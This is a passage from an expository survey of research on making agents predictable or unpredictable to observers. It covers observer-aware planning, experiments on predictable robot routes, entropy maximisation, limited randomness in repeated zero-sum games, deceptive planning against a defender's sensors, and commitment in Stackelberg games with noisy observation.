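Planning this way is hard because the observer's belief depends on everything the agent has done so far, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Miura and Zilberstein prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete over a finite number of steps, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though solving it may take an enormous amount of time. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) makes the problem more manageable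 by considering only a grid of possible beliefs. An agent may also be able to tell the observer what it wants. Miura and Zilberstein let the agent combine actions with messages in *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*.

The framework is less convenient when the observer wants to predict actions. A type stays fixed while the agent acts, so predicting a whole route requires a separate type for every possible route.

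### Counting the observer's wrong guesses

Lepers and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, avoid this by counting the observer's wrong predictions step by step. If $m$ actions are tied as the most likely in the current state, the observer guesses each with probability $1/m$. The agent's reward for an action is the probability that the observer guesses it, minus 1:

$$R(s,a) = \mathrm{pred}(a \mid s) - 1$$

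In a corridor with only one sensible way to go, the agent gets a reward of 0 for going that way. In a room with two equally good directions, it gets $-\tfrac12$ for taking either. An action that the observer would never guess earns $-1$. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, a policy's value is minus the expected number of wrong guesses the observer makes.

Suppose a robot has to cross an empty room from one corner to the opposite corner, four cells to the right and four up. A corridor also connects the two corners, but it is two steps longer. The observer expects the robot to take a shortest route and considers all equally good next steps equally likely.

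If the robot tosses a coin whenever it has a choice, it makes an average of 5.8 moves before only one direction is left. The observer guesses wrong on half of these moves, or 2.9 on average. If the robot goes straight to the nearest wall that leads to its destination, it makes only four ambiguous moves, and the observer guesses wrong on an average of 2.

The corridor is better still, with an expected total of 1.5 errors. The observer always guesses wrong when the robot enters it. After one step, going on and turning back are equally short, so the observer has an even chance of being wrong again. From then on, going forward is the only shortest route, so the observer makes no more errors. Lepers and colleagues calculate the same three values for their first maze, where the most predictable route takes 17 steps instead of 15.

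The reward contains no penalty for distance, but the observer's expectations limit how long a detour the robot will take. If the corridor were four steps longer than the room, the observer would spend more steps expecting the robot to turn back and would make 2.5 errors on average, so the robot would choose the room. This calculation assumes the observer thinks the robot only wants to reach its destination quickly. An observer who knew the robot was trying to be predictable might expect it to take the corridor.

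Predictability can still conflict with the agent's main task. In another of the paper's examples, a firefighting robot passes up the nearest fire or water source for one that is easier to predict. Lepers and colleagues suggest adding the task reward to the prediction reward, or minimising prediction errors while keeping the task reward above some level.

Their method is also much easier to compute than a general observer-aware process. The observer's guess depends only on the current state, so the planner can solve one ordinary decision problem to find what the observer expects and another to choose the agent's policy. But because the guess ignores the robot's earlier moves, the observer never learns how the robot chooses between equally short routes.

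### An agent that stands still is perfectly predictable

An agent rewarded for being predictable might never finish its task. Lepers and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the observer predicts actions, sees the agent's state and expects it to reach the goal as efficiently as possible. An agent that never reaches the goal must eventually stay within some set of states. Since the observer expects it to get out, the observer must give some probability to an action that leaves the set in at least one of those states. Each time the agent returns to that state and doesn't leave the set, the observer may guess wrongly. The expected number of errors grows without limit, so a policy that reaches the goal is always better.

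The proof fails when the observer predicts the next *state*. In the paper's counterexample, the agent can wait, which always leaves it where it is, or try to reach the goal, which succeeds with probability 0.1. The observer expects the agent to try but, since an attempt fails 90% of the time, predicts that it will stay where it is. Every prediction is correct if the agent waits forever, whereas if it keeps trying, the observer makes exactly one mistake, at the step when it succeeds. The agent therefore gets the highest value, zero, by never reaching the goal.

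The paper gets one detail of this example wrong. It gives the agent in the observer's model a reward of +1 a step, but that agent would do best to wait for ever and collect the reward, so the observer would expect it to wait. With a reward of −1 a step, trying loses an average of 10 points and waiting loses points without limit, so the observer expects the agent to try and the argument works. The paper also concludes that both kinds of prediction guarantee that the agent reaches its goal, which contradicts this result.

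One remedy is to give the agent a small penalty for every step, so that waiting forever adds up to an infinite penalty. Making the agent's state predictable can then be useful where the ground is slippery. In one maze, a robot can take either of two corridors with the same average crossing time, but one has slippery cells. A robot designed to make its actions predictable has no preference between going up and down at the fork. One designed to make its position predictable avoids the slippery corridor, even though its first move that way goes against the observer's expectations.

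### How well people predicted the robot

Lepers and colleagues asked 20 people to predict a robot's moves through seven mazes. Before each move, participants pressed an arrow key to guess its direction. Everyone saw three policies. The *random-optimal* policy chose at random among the moves on a shortest route. The *biased-optimal* policy also took a shortest route but settled ties by a fixed order of preference among the four directions. The *predictable* policy minimised the errors of the model's observer. The researchers excluded one participant whose responses were unusually slow. The remaining 19 made the following average numbers of errors.

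| Maze | Random-optimal | Biased-optimal | Predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 12.8 | 10.1 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The predictable policy made by far the biggest difference in the sixth maze, the largest, which has many small rooms. It took 86 steps there, two more than either of the other policies, but people made about eight fewer errors than with the biased policy. They also responded faster, averaging 310 milliseconds a step, compared with 437 for the biased policy and 482 for the random one.

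In the second, third and fifth mazes, people did better with the biased policy. The model predicted 2.5 errors with this policy in the fifth maze, but people made only 0.6. Lepers and colleagues explain that people quickly learned the robot's habit, which the model's observer can't do. However, the order of preference could change from one maze to the next, so people may also have just expected the robot to keep going straight. They tended to make mistakes when the predictable robot changed direction, and the researchers suggest adding the robot's current direction to the model.

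So a consistent habit may be enough in a simple place, and it takes no extra steps. It is harder to tell from this experiment how often a habit would fail elsewhere, because the researchers designed the sixth maze to make the biased robot's habit as unhelpful as possible.

People's mistakes also tended to come in runs. Some participants said they planned several guesses ahead and couldn't correct them in time after an unexpected move. In corridors, many pressed the next key within 150 milliseconds, too fast to be reacting to what they had just seen. One surprising turn can therefore cause more errors than the model accounts for, because the observer in the model makes a new guess at every step.

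Eleven participants ranked the predictable robot as the easiest to anticipate, seven chose the biased one and one chose the random one. Some were still surprised by the predictable robot's first choice of direction, especially in the sixth maze, but they predicted that robot better there.

### Observers who see only part of the route

In 2025, Lepers and colleagues extended the approach to an observer who can see the agent only in some places. The observer has to estimate where the agent is before predicting what it will do next.

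In one example, a robot has three possible destinations, and the observer can see only one row of the maze. A robot heading for the left destination goes to the leftmost visible cell and returns to it several times before going on. It loses reward at every step when the observer is unsure of its goal, so if it has a long way left to go, a few extra steps to make the observer more certain are worthwhile. It doesn't make these extra trips when the destination is close. In another maze, the observer has only a 50% chance of noticing the robot in a visible cell, and the robot takes a longer route that passes through more visible cells.

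Action prediction also loses its guarantee when the observer can't see everything. In one maze, the observer believes that the robot is probably in a corridor where it has to go down. The robot is actually in a different corridor, where it can keep trying to go down forever. The observer guesses every action correctly despite being wrong about the robot's location, and the robot never reaches its goal.

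Adding a small penalty for each step fixes this. The robot then passes through a visible cell early on, so the observer can see which route it is taking, even though it has to cross an empty room afterwards. If later errors count slightly less than earlier ones, the observer makes about 1.5 errors on this route, compared with 3.3 when the robot plans only to arrive quickly.

When the observer predicts positions in the same maze, the robot steps back at one point. The observer's model allows for occasional random moves, and by then it assigns enough probability to the robot having gone backwards to make that step worthwhile. The robot is rewarded for matching the observer's guess, so it can gain by moving to match the observer's mistaken belief instead of correcting it.

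### Penalising surprising movements

Robots and cars that share a space also have to predict one another. Chiva Gil, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination*, start from the fact that such a robot already has a model for predicting others. It can run the same model on itself to estimate what they expect it to do. The planner then adds a penalty for departing from that prediction:

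$$J = \sum_k \left[J_k + \gamma^k \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_k \,\|\, q_k)\right]$$

$J_k$ is the ordinary cost of step $k$, such as a penalty for being far from the goal. The distribution $p_k$ describes where the robot plans to be at that step, and $q_k$ is the model's prediction of where it will be. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is again the observer's extra surprise, and $\lambda$ weights this surprise against the task. The factor $\gamma < 1$ shrinks the penalty for later steps, because observers will have updated their predictions by then.

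If $\lambda$ is too large, the robot may sacrifice its own goal to do what others expect. In one simulation, the robot wants to reach B, but the observer starts out 70% confident that it is heading for A. With a high $\lambda$, the robot moves in a way that fits this belief. The observer becomes more confident in A, which increases the penalty for turning towards B, and the robot fails to reach B. A legible robot would have corrected the observer's mistake early through its movement.

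The penalty is more useful when several robots have to settle on one of several equally good arrangements. In another simulation, four robots start at the corners of a square, and each has to swap places with the robot opposite. They can all pass on the left or all pass on the right, much as the two friends in the meeting game can choose either café. The prediction model is slightly biased towards one of these, and the penalty pushes every robot towards it. With $\lambda = 2.5$, the average change in a robot's plan from one moment to the next fell by about three quarters. Doubling $\lambda$ made little further difference.

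Cars at a junction can get stuck if each predicts that the other will hesitate. Without the penalty, cars got stuck in 30% of T-junction runs and 73% of lane-merge runs. With it, none did. In the lane merge, the merging car consistently gave way, as human drivers usually do and as the model had learned to predict. This result depends on the cars having the same or similar prediction models. Chiva Gil and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could agree on a shared model.

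They also tested a single simulated car in four scenes from recordings of human drivers. Without the penalty, it collided in between 27% and 87% of its runs, depending on the scene. With $\lambda = 75$, it never collided. But the other cars followed their recorded paths whatever the simulated car did, so the improvement couldn't have come from them predicting it better. Chiva Gil and colleagues think driving more like a human kept the car in situations resembling those in the model's training data, where the model predicted *other* cars more accurately. The weight still needed careful tuning. With $\lambda = 120$, the car collided in 23% of its runs at one crossing and covered half the distance it had without the penalty.

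## Choosing to be hard to predict

An agent that doesn't want others to predict it usually has to randomise, but the most random strategy isn't always the best one. Complete randomness is best in ordinary matching pennies because every wrong guess is worth the same to the agent. Suppose instead that the agent gets 2 points for an unpredicted Left, 1 for an unpredicted Right and nothing for a predicted move. Let $q$ be the probability that it plays Left. If the observer always guesses Left, the agent scores only when it plays Right, and averages $1-q$ points. If the observer always guesses Right, the agent averages $2q$.

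An observer who knows $q$ will make the guess that leaves the agent with less, so the agent can count on only

$$\min(1-q,\; 2q)$$

This is largest when the two amounts are equal, which happens at $q = \tfrac13$. The agent then averages 2/3 of a point whatever the observer guesses. If the agent mixed evenly, the observer would guess Left every time and the agent would average only 1/2 a point.

The *minimax* approach is to pick the strategy with the best worst case. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the observer in a zero-sum game always has a strategy that keeps the agent from averaging more than that worst-case payoff. Here, the observer does this by guessing Left two thirds of the time, so the agent averages 2/3 from either move.

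The better mixture is easier to predict by both main measures. Its entropy is 0.92 bits instead of 1, and the best guess is correct two thirds of the time instead of half. But the best guess is Right, and the agent loses less when the observer predicts Right than when the observer predicts Left. If an unpredicted Left were worth 100 points, the agent should play Left only once in 101 rounds. The observer would still have to guess Left almost every time, so the agent could nearly always play Right safely.

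The textbook chapter *Two-person zero-sum games* describes a version of this problem, a betting game called Pick-a-Hand. A hider puts one coin in his left hand or two in his right, and a chooser wins whatever is in the hand she picks. The hider wants to predict her choice and use the other hand. She should pick the right hand only a third of the time, even though it may hold two coins, and she shouldn't pay more than two thirds of a coin to play.

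### Maximising entropy while doing a job

To find its best mixture, an agent has to know what each wrong guess is worth. A patrol robot may not know what an intruder would do with a correct prediction. Planners therefore often maximise entropy instead, and add a condition to make sure the robot still does its job. Paruchuri and colleagues took this approach in 2006, maximising the entropy of an agent's policy while keeping its expected reward above a threshold. Hibbard and colleagues use the entropy of the path, where $X_t$ is the agent's state at step $t$:

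$$\max_{\pi}\; H(X_1, X_2, \dots) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t)\Big] \ge \Gamma$$

Suppose a robot can take one of two corridors, and only the first leads to its charger, which is worth a reward of 1. If the threshold $\Gamma$ is 0.5, the robot can choose by tossing a fair coin, which gives its choice 1 bit of entropy. If $\Gamma$ is 0.9, the robot has to take the first corridor at least 90% of the time, which leaves at most 0.47 bits. Because the threshold applies to the average reward, a robot with 0.47 bits still misses the charger on about one trip in ten.

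In *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Savas and colleagues let the designer set the required probability of completing a task, such as visiting one area and then another without entering a third. They also prove that the version of the problem with a reward threshold is *convex*, correcting an earlier claim that it isn't, and give a method that finds the best policy in polynomial time. In a problem that isn't convex, a solver can get stuck on a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

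Their method uses the fact that the entropy of a path is a sum over states:

$$H = \sum_s \xi_s\, L(s)$$

Here $\xi_s$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$, and $L(s)$ is the entropy of the next state after $s$. An agent can therefore become less predictable by returning to places where it has a choice, and it may be able to do this without limit. For example, suppose a robot can wait at a door indefinitely. If it goes through with probability 1/2 at each step, its path has 2 bits of entropy, because the observer doesn't know when it will leave. If it goes through with probability 1/100, its path has about 8.1 bits. Smaller probabilities give even more, but a robot that never leaves has zero entropy, so there is no best policy. Savas and colleagues call this case *unbounded*. Their procedure can find a policy with any entropy the designer specifies, but the designer has to decide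 how much delay is acceptable.

*Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) instead maximises the entropy rate for a robot that has to patrol forever, considering only policies that are certain to carry out the task.

Hibbard and colleagues justify maximising total entropy with the *chain rule*, which splits the entropy of a path at any step $k$:

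$$H(X_1,\dots,X_n) = H(X_1,\dots,X_{k-1}) + H(X_k,\dots,X_n \mid X_1,\dots,X_{k-1})$$

The last term is the observer's average uncertainty about the rest of the path after seeing the start. An agent can sometimes raise the total by making the start more random and the rest less so, so Hibbard and colleagues go too far in concluding that maximising the total also maximises this uncertainty at every step.

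For example, suppose door A leads to one route and door B leads to four. An agent maximises entropy by taking each of the five routes equally often, which gives 2.32 bits. Seeing which door the agent uses reduces this by 0.72 bits on average, to 1.60. An agent that always uses door B and chooses equally among its four routes has an entropy of only 2 bits, but seeing the door doesn't reduce it. If the observer sees the door before predicting the route, the second agent is therefore harder to predict on average.

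### An agent that can't see where it is

Hibbard and colleagues prove that an agent that sees its own state fully can randomise its path at least as well as one that doesn't, even though a robot that is unsure where it is might seem harder to predict. The agent with full sight can always imitate the other by randomly generating, at each step, a sensor reading that the other might have received in that state, and then acting as the other would. Both agents then take each path with the same probability and earn the same expected reward. The argument therefore still works with a reward threshold, although Hibbard and colleagues state the theorem without one.

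Poor sensors also make planning harder. Even deciding whether any policy meets the reward threshold is PSPACE-complete over a finite number of steps. Hibbard and colleagues therefore give the agent a small number of memory states and look for a policy that no small change would improve. In one example, an agent whose sensors give it no useful information has to reach a target in a model with 15 states. With one memory state, it couldn't randomise at all without risking failure. A second let it randomise at one more step, and adding more than five brought no further gains.

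Their examples measure entropy but don't include a predictor, so they don't show how often one would guess wrong. Entropy also treats all wrong guesses as equally valuable. In the game with Left and Right, a planner that maximised entropy would choose the even mixture and give up a quarter of what the agent could secure.

### Getting the most from limited randomness

So far, the agent has been able to randomise as much as it likes. In *Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy*, Neyman and Okada (2000) study how well an agent can do in a long zero-sum game when it has a limited average number of random bits per round and the observer has no limits.

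Suppose the agent has half a bit of randomness per round in matching pennies. It could spread this evenly by playing heads with 89% probability in every round, since a coin with those odds has half a bit of entropy. The observer would always guess heads, and the agent would evade the guess 11% of the time. Or the agent could toss a fair coin every other round and always play heads in between. The observer would be right in all the fixed rounds but wrong in half the others, so the agent would evade the guess 25% of the time.

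The second plan works better because small departures from a habit use a lot of entropy. Going from never playing tails to playing it 11% of the time takes half a bit, the same amount as going from 11% to 50%.

Neyman and Okada's theorem covers every repeated zero-sum game. Let $U(r)$ be the most the agent can guarantee in a single round with a mixed strategy of at most $r$ bits. In a long game with an average of $r$ bits per round, the most it can guarantee approaches $(\mathrm{cav}\,U)(r)$, where $\mathrm{cav}\,U$ is the smallest concave function that is never below $U$. The graph of $\mathrm{cav}\,U$ bridges any dip in $U$ with a straight line, and each point on that line represents switching between the strategies at its two ends. In matching pennies, if the payoff is how often the agent evades the guess, the line runs from 0 at zero bits to 1/2 at one bit. With an average of half a bit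 per round, the agent can guarantee 1/4 by tossing a fair coin in every other round.

A fair coin isn't always the best way to use the bits. In the game where an unpredicted Left is worth 2 and an unpredicted Right is worth 1, an agent with half a bit per round has these options.

| Plan | Points secured per round |
|---|---|
| Play Left 11% of the time in every round | 0.22 |
| Toss a fair coin in half the rounds | 0.25 |
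| Play Left one third of the time in about 54% of the rounds | 0.36 |

In the last two plans, the agent plays a fixed move in the remaining rounds and earns nothing from them.

Neyman and Okada came to this problem by studying agents with limited memory. Suppose an agent picks a small program at random before the game and follows it throughout. Programs with $m$ internal states can carry out only a limited number of strategies, so the choice contains at most on the order of $m \log m$ bits of randomness. If $m \log m$ grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the agent eventually does no better than if it had played a fixed move known to the observer.

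*Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) shows how an observer can exploit a shortage of randomness. Suppose the agent has $rn$ random bits for $n$ rounds, and the observer knows how the agent turns these bits into moves. The observer lists all $2^{rn}$ possible strings of bits and works out what the agent would play with each. Each round, it predicts the move that most of the remaining strings lead to, then sees the real move and crosses out every string that would have led to a different one.

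If a share $p$ of the remaining sets agree with the prediction, the observer gains an average of $2p-1$ points in that round. It also learns an average of $H(p)$ bits about the agent's random bits, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. For every $p$ between 1/2 and 1,

$$(2p-1) + H(p) \ge 1$$

So in each round, points and bits add up to at least 1. The observer can't learn more than $rn$ bits in total, so it gains at least $n - rn$ points, or $1-r$ per round. When $r$ is one half, it gains at least half a point per round and is right at least 75% of the time, however the agent uses its half bit. Points and bits add up to exactly 1 only when $p$ is 1/2 or 1, so any other odds waste some of the agent's randomness.

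Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015) find in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* that the same is broadly true of other zero-sum games. A player that needs $\beta$ bits to play an equilibrium once needs at least $n\beta$ bits to play one over $n$ rounds.

Players who can gain by cooperating may need far less randomness. In one of Hubáček and colleagues' examples, two players each earn 3 points per round if they cooperate. A player who breaks the arrangement earns 6 in that round, but the other punishes it by holding it to −3 or less per round for the rest of the game. Both players can therefore cooperate in every round except the last, when no punishment can follow, and toss a coin only then. Each can predict nearly all of the other's moves but can't profit from doing so. This threat wouldn't work in a zero-sum game, because the players earn no more in equilibrium than they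 could guarantee themselves.

### Pseudorandom numbers and biased coins

Budinich and Fortnow's observer has to examine an enormous number of possibilities, which a real observer may not have time to do. In that case, the agent needs only a short random *seed* and a program that stretches it into a long sequence of moves. Budinich and Fortnow show that this works against any observer with a realistic amount of computing time if *one-way functions* exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography depends on them, although nobody has proved that they exist.

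Hubáček and colleagues show that if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) don't exist, an efficient observer can learn enough about an agent's random seed to gain an advantage in essentially any repeated zero-sum game where the agent has to randomize its moves. The guaranteed advantage is small, because the observer is sure to exploit what it learns in only one round. For a software agent, keeping the seed secret may matter more than finding extra random bits, since anyone who has the seed and the program can predict every move.

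*How to play with a biased coin?* (Gossner and Vieille, 2002) is about an agent that can't randomise by itself but privately sees a random signal before each move. Suppose the signal is a coin that lands heads 11% of the time. If the agent plays tails when the coin lands heads, and heads otherwise, it evades the guess 11% of the time in matching pennies. It can do better by saving up the results of many tosses. Each toss contains about half a bit of entropy, so a long series of tosses can supply nearly half as many fair coin flips. By using these flips in nearly half the rounds and playing fixed moves in the rest, the agent can evade close to 25% of the guesses.

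In *The controlled biased coin problem* (2011), a coin's odds depend on the agent's action. Such an agent may have reason to choose a less profitable move if that move produces more randomness for later rounds.

### How quickly a fixed rule fails

An agent that uses no randomness is safe only until the observer works out its rule. In *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, Blum and Dutz show how fast this can happen when the observer knows what kind of rule to look for, even if it doesn't know the rules of the game. Their simplest agent always plays a move that beats the observer's previous one. If there are $n$ moves, the observer tries each of them once and notes the responses. It then wins every round after the first $n+1$, or from the fifth round on in rock-paper-scissors.

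Another of their agents commits the gambler's fallacy. It treats the observer's least-used move as overdue and plays a move that beats it. In rock-paper-scissors, the observer can win every round from the ninth onwards. The observer first learns that the agent plays rock when scissors is overdue, and then that paper beats rock. Next, it plays the other moves until scissors is overdue again, and from then on plays only paper. Scissors stays overdue, so the agent keeps playing rock and losing.

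An observer who doesn't know which moves beat which can predict every move and still lose. Blum and Dutz construct a game with six moves in which an observer has a mistaken payoff table that fits everything the agent does. The observer predicts the agent correctly but picks the wrong replies, so it loses two rounds out of three and ties the rest.

People have habits, even if they don't follow such rules exactly. Blum and Dutz cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which rock-paper-scissors players were more likely to repeat a move after winning with it and, after losing, to shift to the next move in the order rock, paper, scissors.

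Competition can make people's choices more random. Rapoport and Budescu found in 1992 that people playing repeated matching pennies produced sequences closer to those of a fair coin than people trying to imitate one did. Hubáček and colleagues mention that Halprin and Naor proposed using this effect to collect randomness for computers from people's moves in a zero-sum game.

Lee and colleagues (2004) found that monkeys also chose more randomly only when their opponent could exploit their habits. The monkeys played a version of matching pennies against a computer. When the computer chose at random, they strongly favoured one option, which didn't lower their chance of winning. When it began using patterns in their past choices to predict the next one, they used the two options more evenly, but they still tended to repeat a choice that had just earned a reward and to switch after one that hadn't.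 This habit weakened once the computer also used their past rewards to predict them.

### Hiding a goal or a position

An agent may care more about hiding its destination than its next move. Suppose the robot from the earlier example again starts midway between charging stations X and Y, each three cells up and three to the side. This time it wants to reach X by a shortest route without revealing its destination.

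If the robot picks one of the 20 routes at random, its next step is hard to predict. But its first step to the right reveals its goal, and 80% of the time it takes that step within its first two moves. It can hide its goal until the fourth step by always going straight up for three cells first, but an observer who knows this can predict every step except the fourth, when it turns left or right. A planner that penalised the mutual information between goal and behaviour, as Strouse and colleagues do, would favour going straight up first, whereas one that maximised entropy would choose at random among all 20 routes.

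*Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (Karabag, Milzman and Topcu, 2025) studies an agent that hides its current position. According to the paper, most work on deceptive planning is about hiding a destination instead. In the main example, an attacker crosses an 11-by-11 grid towards a line that a defender is guarding. The defender can move only along the line. The attacker wants to reach the line as far from the defender as possible, and the defender knows this, so the attacker has no goal to hide.

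At each step, the defender can use one of two sensors, one for the attacker's sideways position and one for its distance from the line. Each is right 70% of the time and otherwise off by one cell. The defender picks the sensor it expects to most reduce its uncertainty where its decision matters most.

The defender interprets its sensor readings by assuming that the attacker follows the equilibrium policy. Under that policy, the attacker goes straight ahead at first, because the defender would have time to copy any early sideways move, and then moves sideways at random near the end. The defender therefore rarely checks the attacker's sideways position early on. Karabag and colleagues' deceptive attacker exploits this by moving sideways early. Even when the defender uses the right sensor, it may dismiss an accurate reading as noise, because its model gives that position a very low probability.

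Karabag and colleagues ran 1,000 games with each attacker. The defender's score was the negative of its final distance from the attacker, minus a small penalty for each step. It averaged −0.958 against the attacker it expected and −2.876 against the deceptive one. If both sides could see everything and played their equilibrium policies, the defender would average −0.894, so having only one sensor at a time lowered its score only slightly unless the attacker departed from the expected policy. The deceptive method also improved the attacker's results across 100 randomly generated games, whichever way the defender chose its sensors.

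At each step, the deceptive attacker can pick the action that does best against the defender's current beliefs, so it doesn't need to randomise. But this makes it vulnerable to a defender that knows about the trick, whereas a minimax strategy keeps its guarantee even if the other side knows it. Karabag and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows every reading the defender has received, and that the defender never questions its model of the attacker. A defender that became suspicious after several unlikely readings could start checking the attacker's sideways position earlier.

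## Committing to a strategy that others can see

An agent that plays a minimax strategy loses nothing when the observer learns it. In games that aren't zero-sum, an agent can often benefit when others know its strategy. In the meeting game, for example, the friends are sure to meet if one of them announces a café and can't change its mind.

Economists call a game with this kind of commitment a *Stackelberg game*, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who showed in 1934 how a firm can benefit from choosing its output before a competitor does. The agent is the *leader*, and the observer, who sees the leader's commitment before responding, is the *follower*. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates the advantage with the following game. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

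| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both parties choose at the same time, Up gives the leader one point more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower expects the leader to choose Up and plays Left, so the leader gets 1 point. If the leader commits to Down first, the follower plays Right instead, and the leader gets 2 points.

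Just announcing Down wouldn't work, because the leader would rather play Up and get 3 once the follower had settled on Right. A follower who thinks the leader can still change its mind will therefore play Left. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit Thomas Schelling with pointing out that a useful commitment has to be irreversible and that the other party has to learn of it reliably.

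The leader can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. Suppose it plays Up with probability $q$. The follower expects $q$ points from Left and $1-q$ from Right, so it plays Right whenever $q$ is below one half. The leader then averages

$$3q + 2(1-q) = 2 + q$$

With $q = 0.49$, the leader gets 2.49 points. At $q = 0.5$, the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 2.5 if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour.

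This works only if the follower knows the odds but not the result of the draw. If the leader tossed a fair coin and then visibly committed to whichever action came up, the follower would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, and the leader would average only 1.5.

When the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the best mixed commitment gives the leader at least as much as any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Suppose the leader commits to its strategy from one of these equilibria. Every action the follower uses in that equilibrium is a best reply to this strategy. The follower now picks the best reply that gives the leader the most, so the leader gets at least its equilibrium payoff. A different commitment may give the leader more. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, drop the assumption about ties. They show that the leader's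 possible payoffs then form an interval, which for most games is a single value, and that this interval is still at least as good for the leader as its range of equilibrium payoffs.

A leader that can commit only to a pure strategy has no such guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, it would lose every round. If it can commit to a mixed strategy, its best choice in any zero-sum game is the minimax strategy.

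### When the follower may misread the leader's move

So far, we have assumed that the follower sees the commitment perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight chance of the follower misreading it eliminates the leader's advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, which has these payoffs.

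| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Without commitment, C always gives the leader one point more than S, so both parties play C and get 4 each. A leader that visibly commits to S gets 5, because the follower's best reply to S is also S.

Now suppose the follower gets a signal that shows the wrong action with some small probability $\varepsilon$. Bagwell's argument about *pure equilibria*, in which neither party randomises, has four steps.

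1. In a pure equilibrium, the leader plays one action with certainty, and the follower knows which.
2. Because the signal can be wrong, the follower may see either signal whichever action the leader takes. A follower who is certain of the leader's action will put an unexpected signal down to error.
3. The follower therefore replies to both signals in the same way, with its best reply to the action it expects.
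4. The leader's choice then has no effect on the reply, so the leader might as well be choosing at the same time as the follower.

So both playing S cannot be a pure equilibrium. The follower would play S whatever it saw, so the leader would switch to C and get 6 instead of 5. In the only pure equilibrium, both play C, as they would if the follower saw nothing.

The argument works just as well if the signal is wrong one time in a million. It fails at the second step if the signal is never wrong, because an unexpected signal would then prove that the leader had done something else.

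### The equilibrium that keeps the advantage

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium whose outcome is close to the commitment outcome when the noise is small.

In that equilibrium, the leader plays S with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and C with probability $\varepsilon$. When the follower sees C, either the leader played S and the signal was wrong, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon$, or the leader played C and the signal was right, which has probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. These probabilities are equal, so the follower thinks S and C are equally likely and expects 2.5 points from either reply.

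The follower is therefore willing to randomise after seeing C. To keep the leader willing to randomise as well, it has to reply with S with probability

$$\frac{1-4\varepsilon}{2-4\varepsilon}$$

With 1% noise, the leader plays S 99% of the time. The follower always plays S after seeing S and plays S 49% of the time after seeing C. The leader averages about 4.99 points, almost as much as the 5 it would get if the follower saw its move without noise.

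In Bagwell's game, the leader occasionally plays C so that the follower has a reason to believe what it sees. This is an unusual purpose for randomising, which a penalty taker, for example, does so that the goalkeeper can't predict the shot.

The game has a third equilibrium in which the leader plays S only 1% of the time. The table compares all three when the noise is 1%.

| Leader plays S | Follower plays S after seeing S | Follower plays S after seeing C | Leader's average | Follower's average |
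|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 4 | 4 |
| 1% of the time | 51% | 0% | 4.01 | 3.97 |
| 99% of the time | 100% | 49% | 4.99 | 2.01 |

Turocy calculates that the equilibrium with a high probability of S exists as long as the signal is right at least 75% of the time. The leader's average falls gradually as the noise increases, reaching 4.5 at 25% noise. With any more noise, the only equilibrium is for both to play C, and the leader's average drops to 4.

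### Which equilibrium to expect

Bagwell proved that noise rules out the commitment outcome as a pure equilibrium, but van Damme and Hurkens proved that a mixed equilibrium close to it still exists. Whether noise destroys the advantage of commitment therefore depends on which equilibrium the parties reach. They have opposing preferences about this, because the leader does better in the equilibrium where it plays S 99% of the time and the follower does better in the one where the leader never plays S.

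Van Damme and Hurkens combine two theories of how rational players select an equilibrium, and find that the combination selects the equilibrium that favours the leader. Schlag and Oechsler (1997), in *Loss of Commitment?*, instead study where players end up when they gradually adapt or learn. Only one of the processes they study, in which players continuously move towards their best response, always leads to the outcome near commitment. All the others can lead to both players choosing C, and in typical cases this is the only long-run result, even when the noise is close to zero.

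Some incentives push leaders back toward the mixed equilibrium. If leaders played S more than 99% of the time, followers would do best to play S after either signal, and leaders would then gain by playing C. If leaders played S less often, followers would do best to believe the signal, and leaders would gain by playing S. But in equilibrium, a leader gets the same payoff from both actions, so it has no reason of its own to play C exactly as often as the signal is wrong.

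The reply doesn't cover every kind of commitment. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that in games with several leaders and followers, small noise is guaranteed to leave an equilibrium close to at least one outcome of the game without noise only if payoffs are *generic*, meaning they have no special coincidences such as exact ties. *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (Bhaskar, 2009) finds an exception when a leader has to buy an essential input from a supplier that sets the price, where no mixed equilibrium with noise comes close to the outcome with perfect observation.

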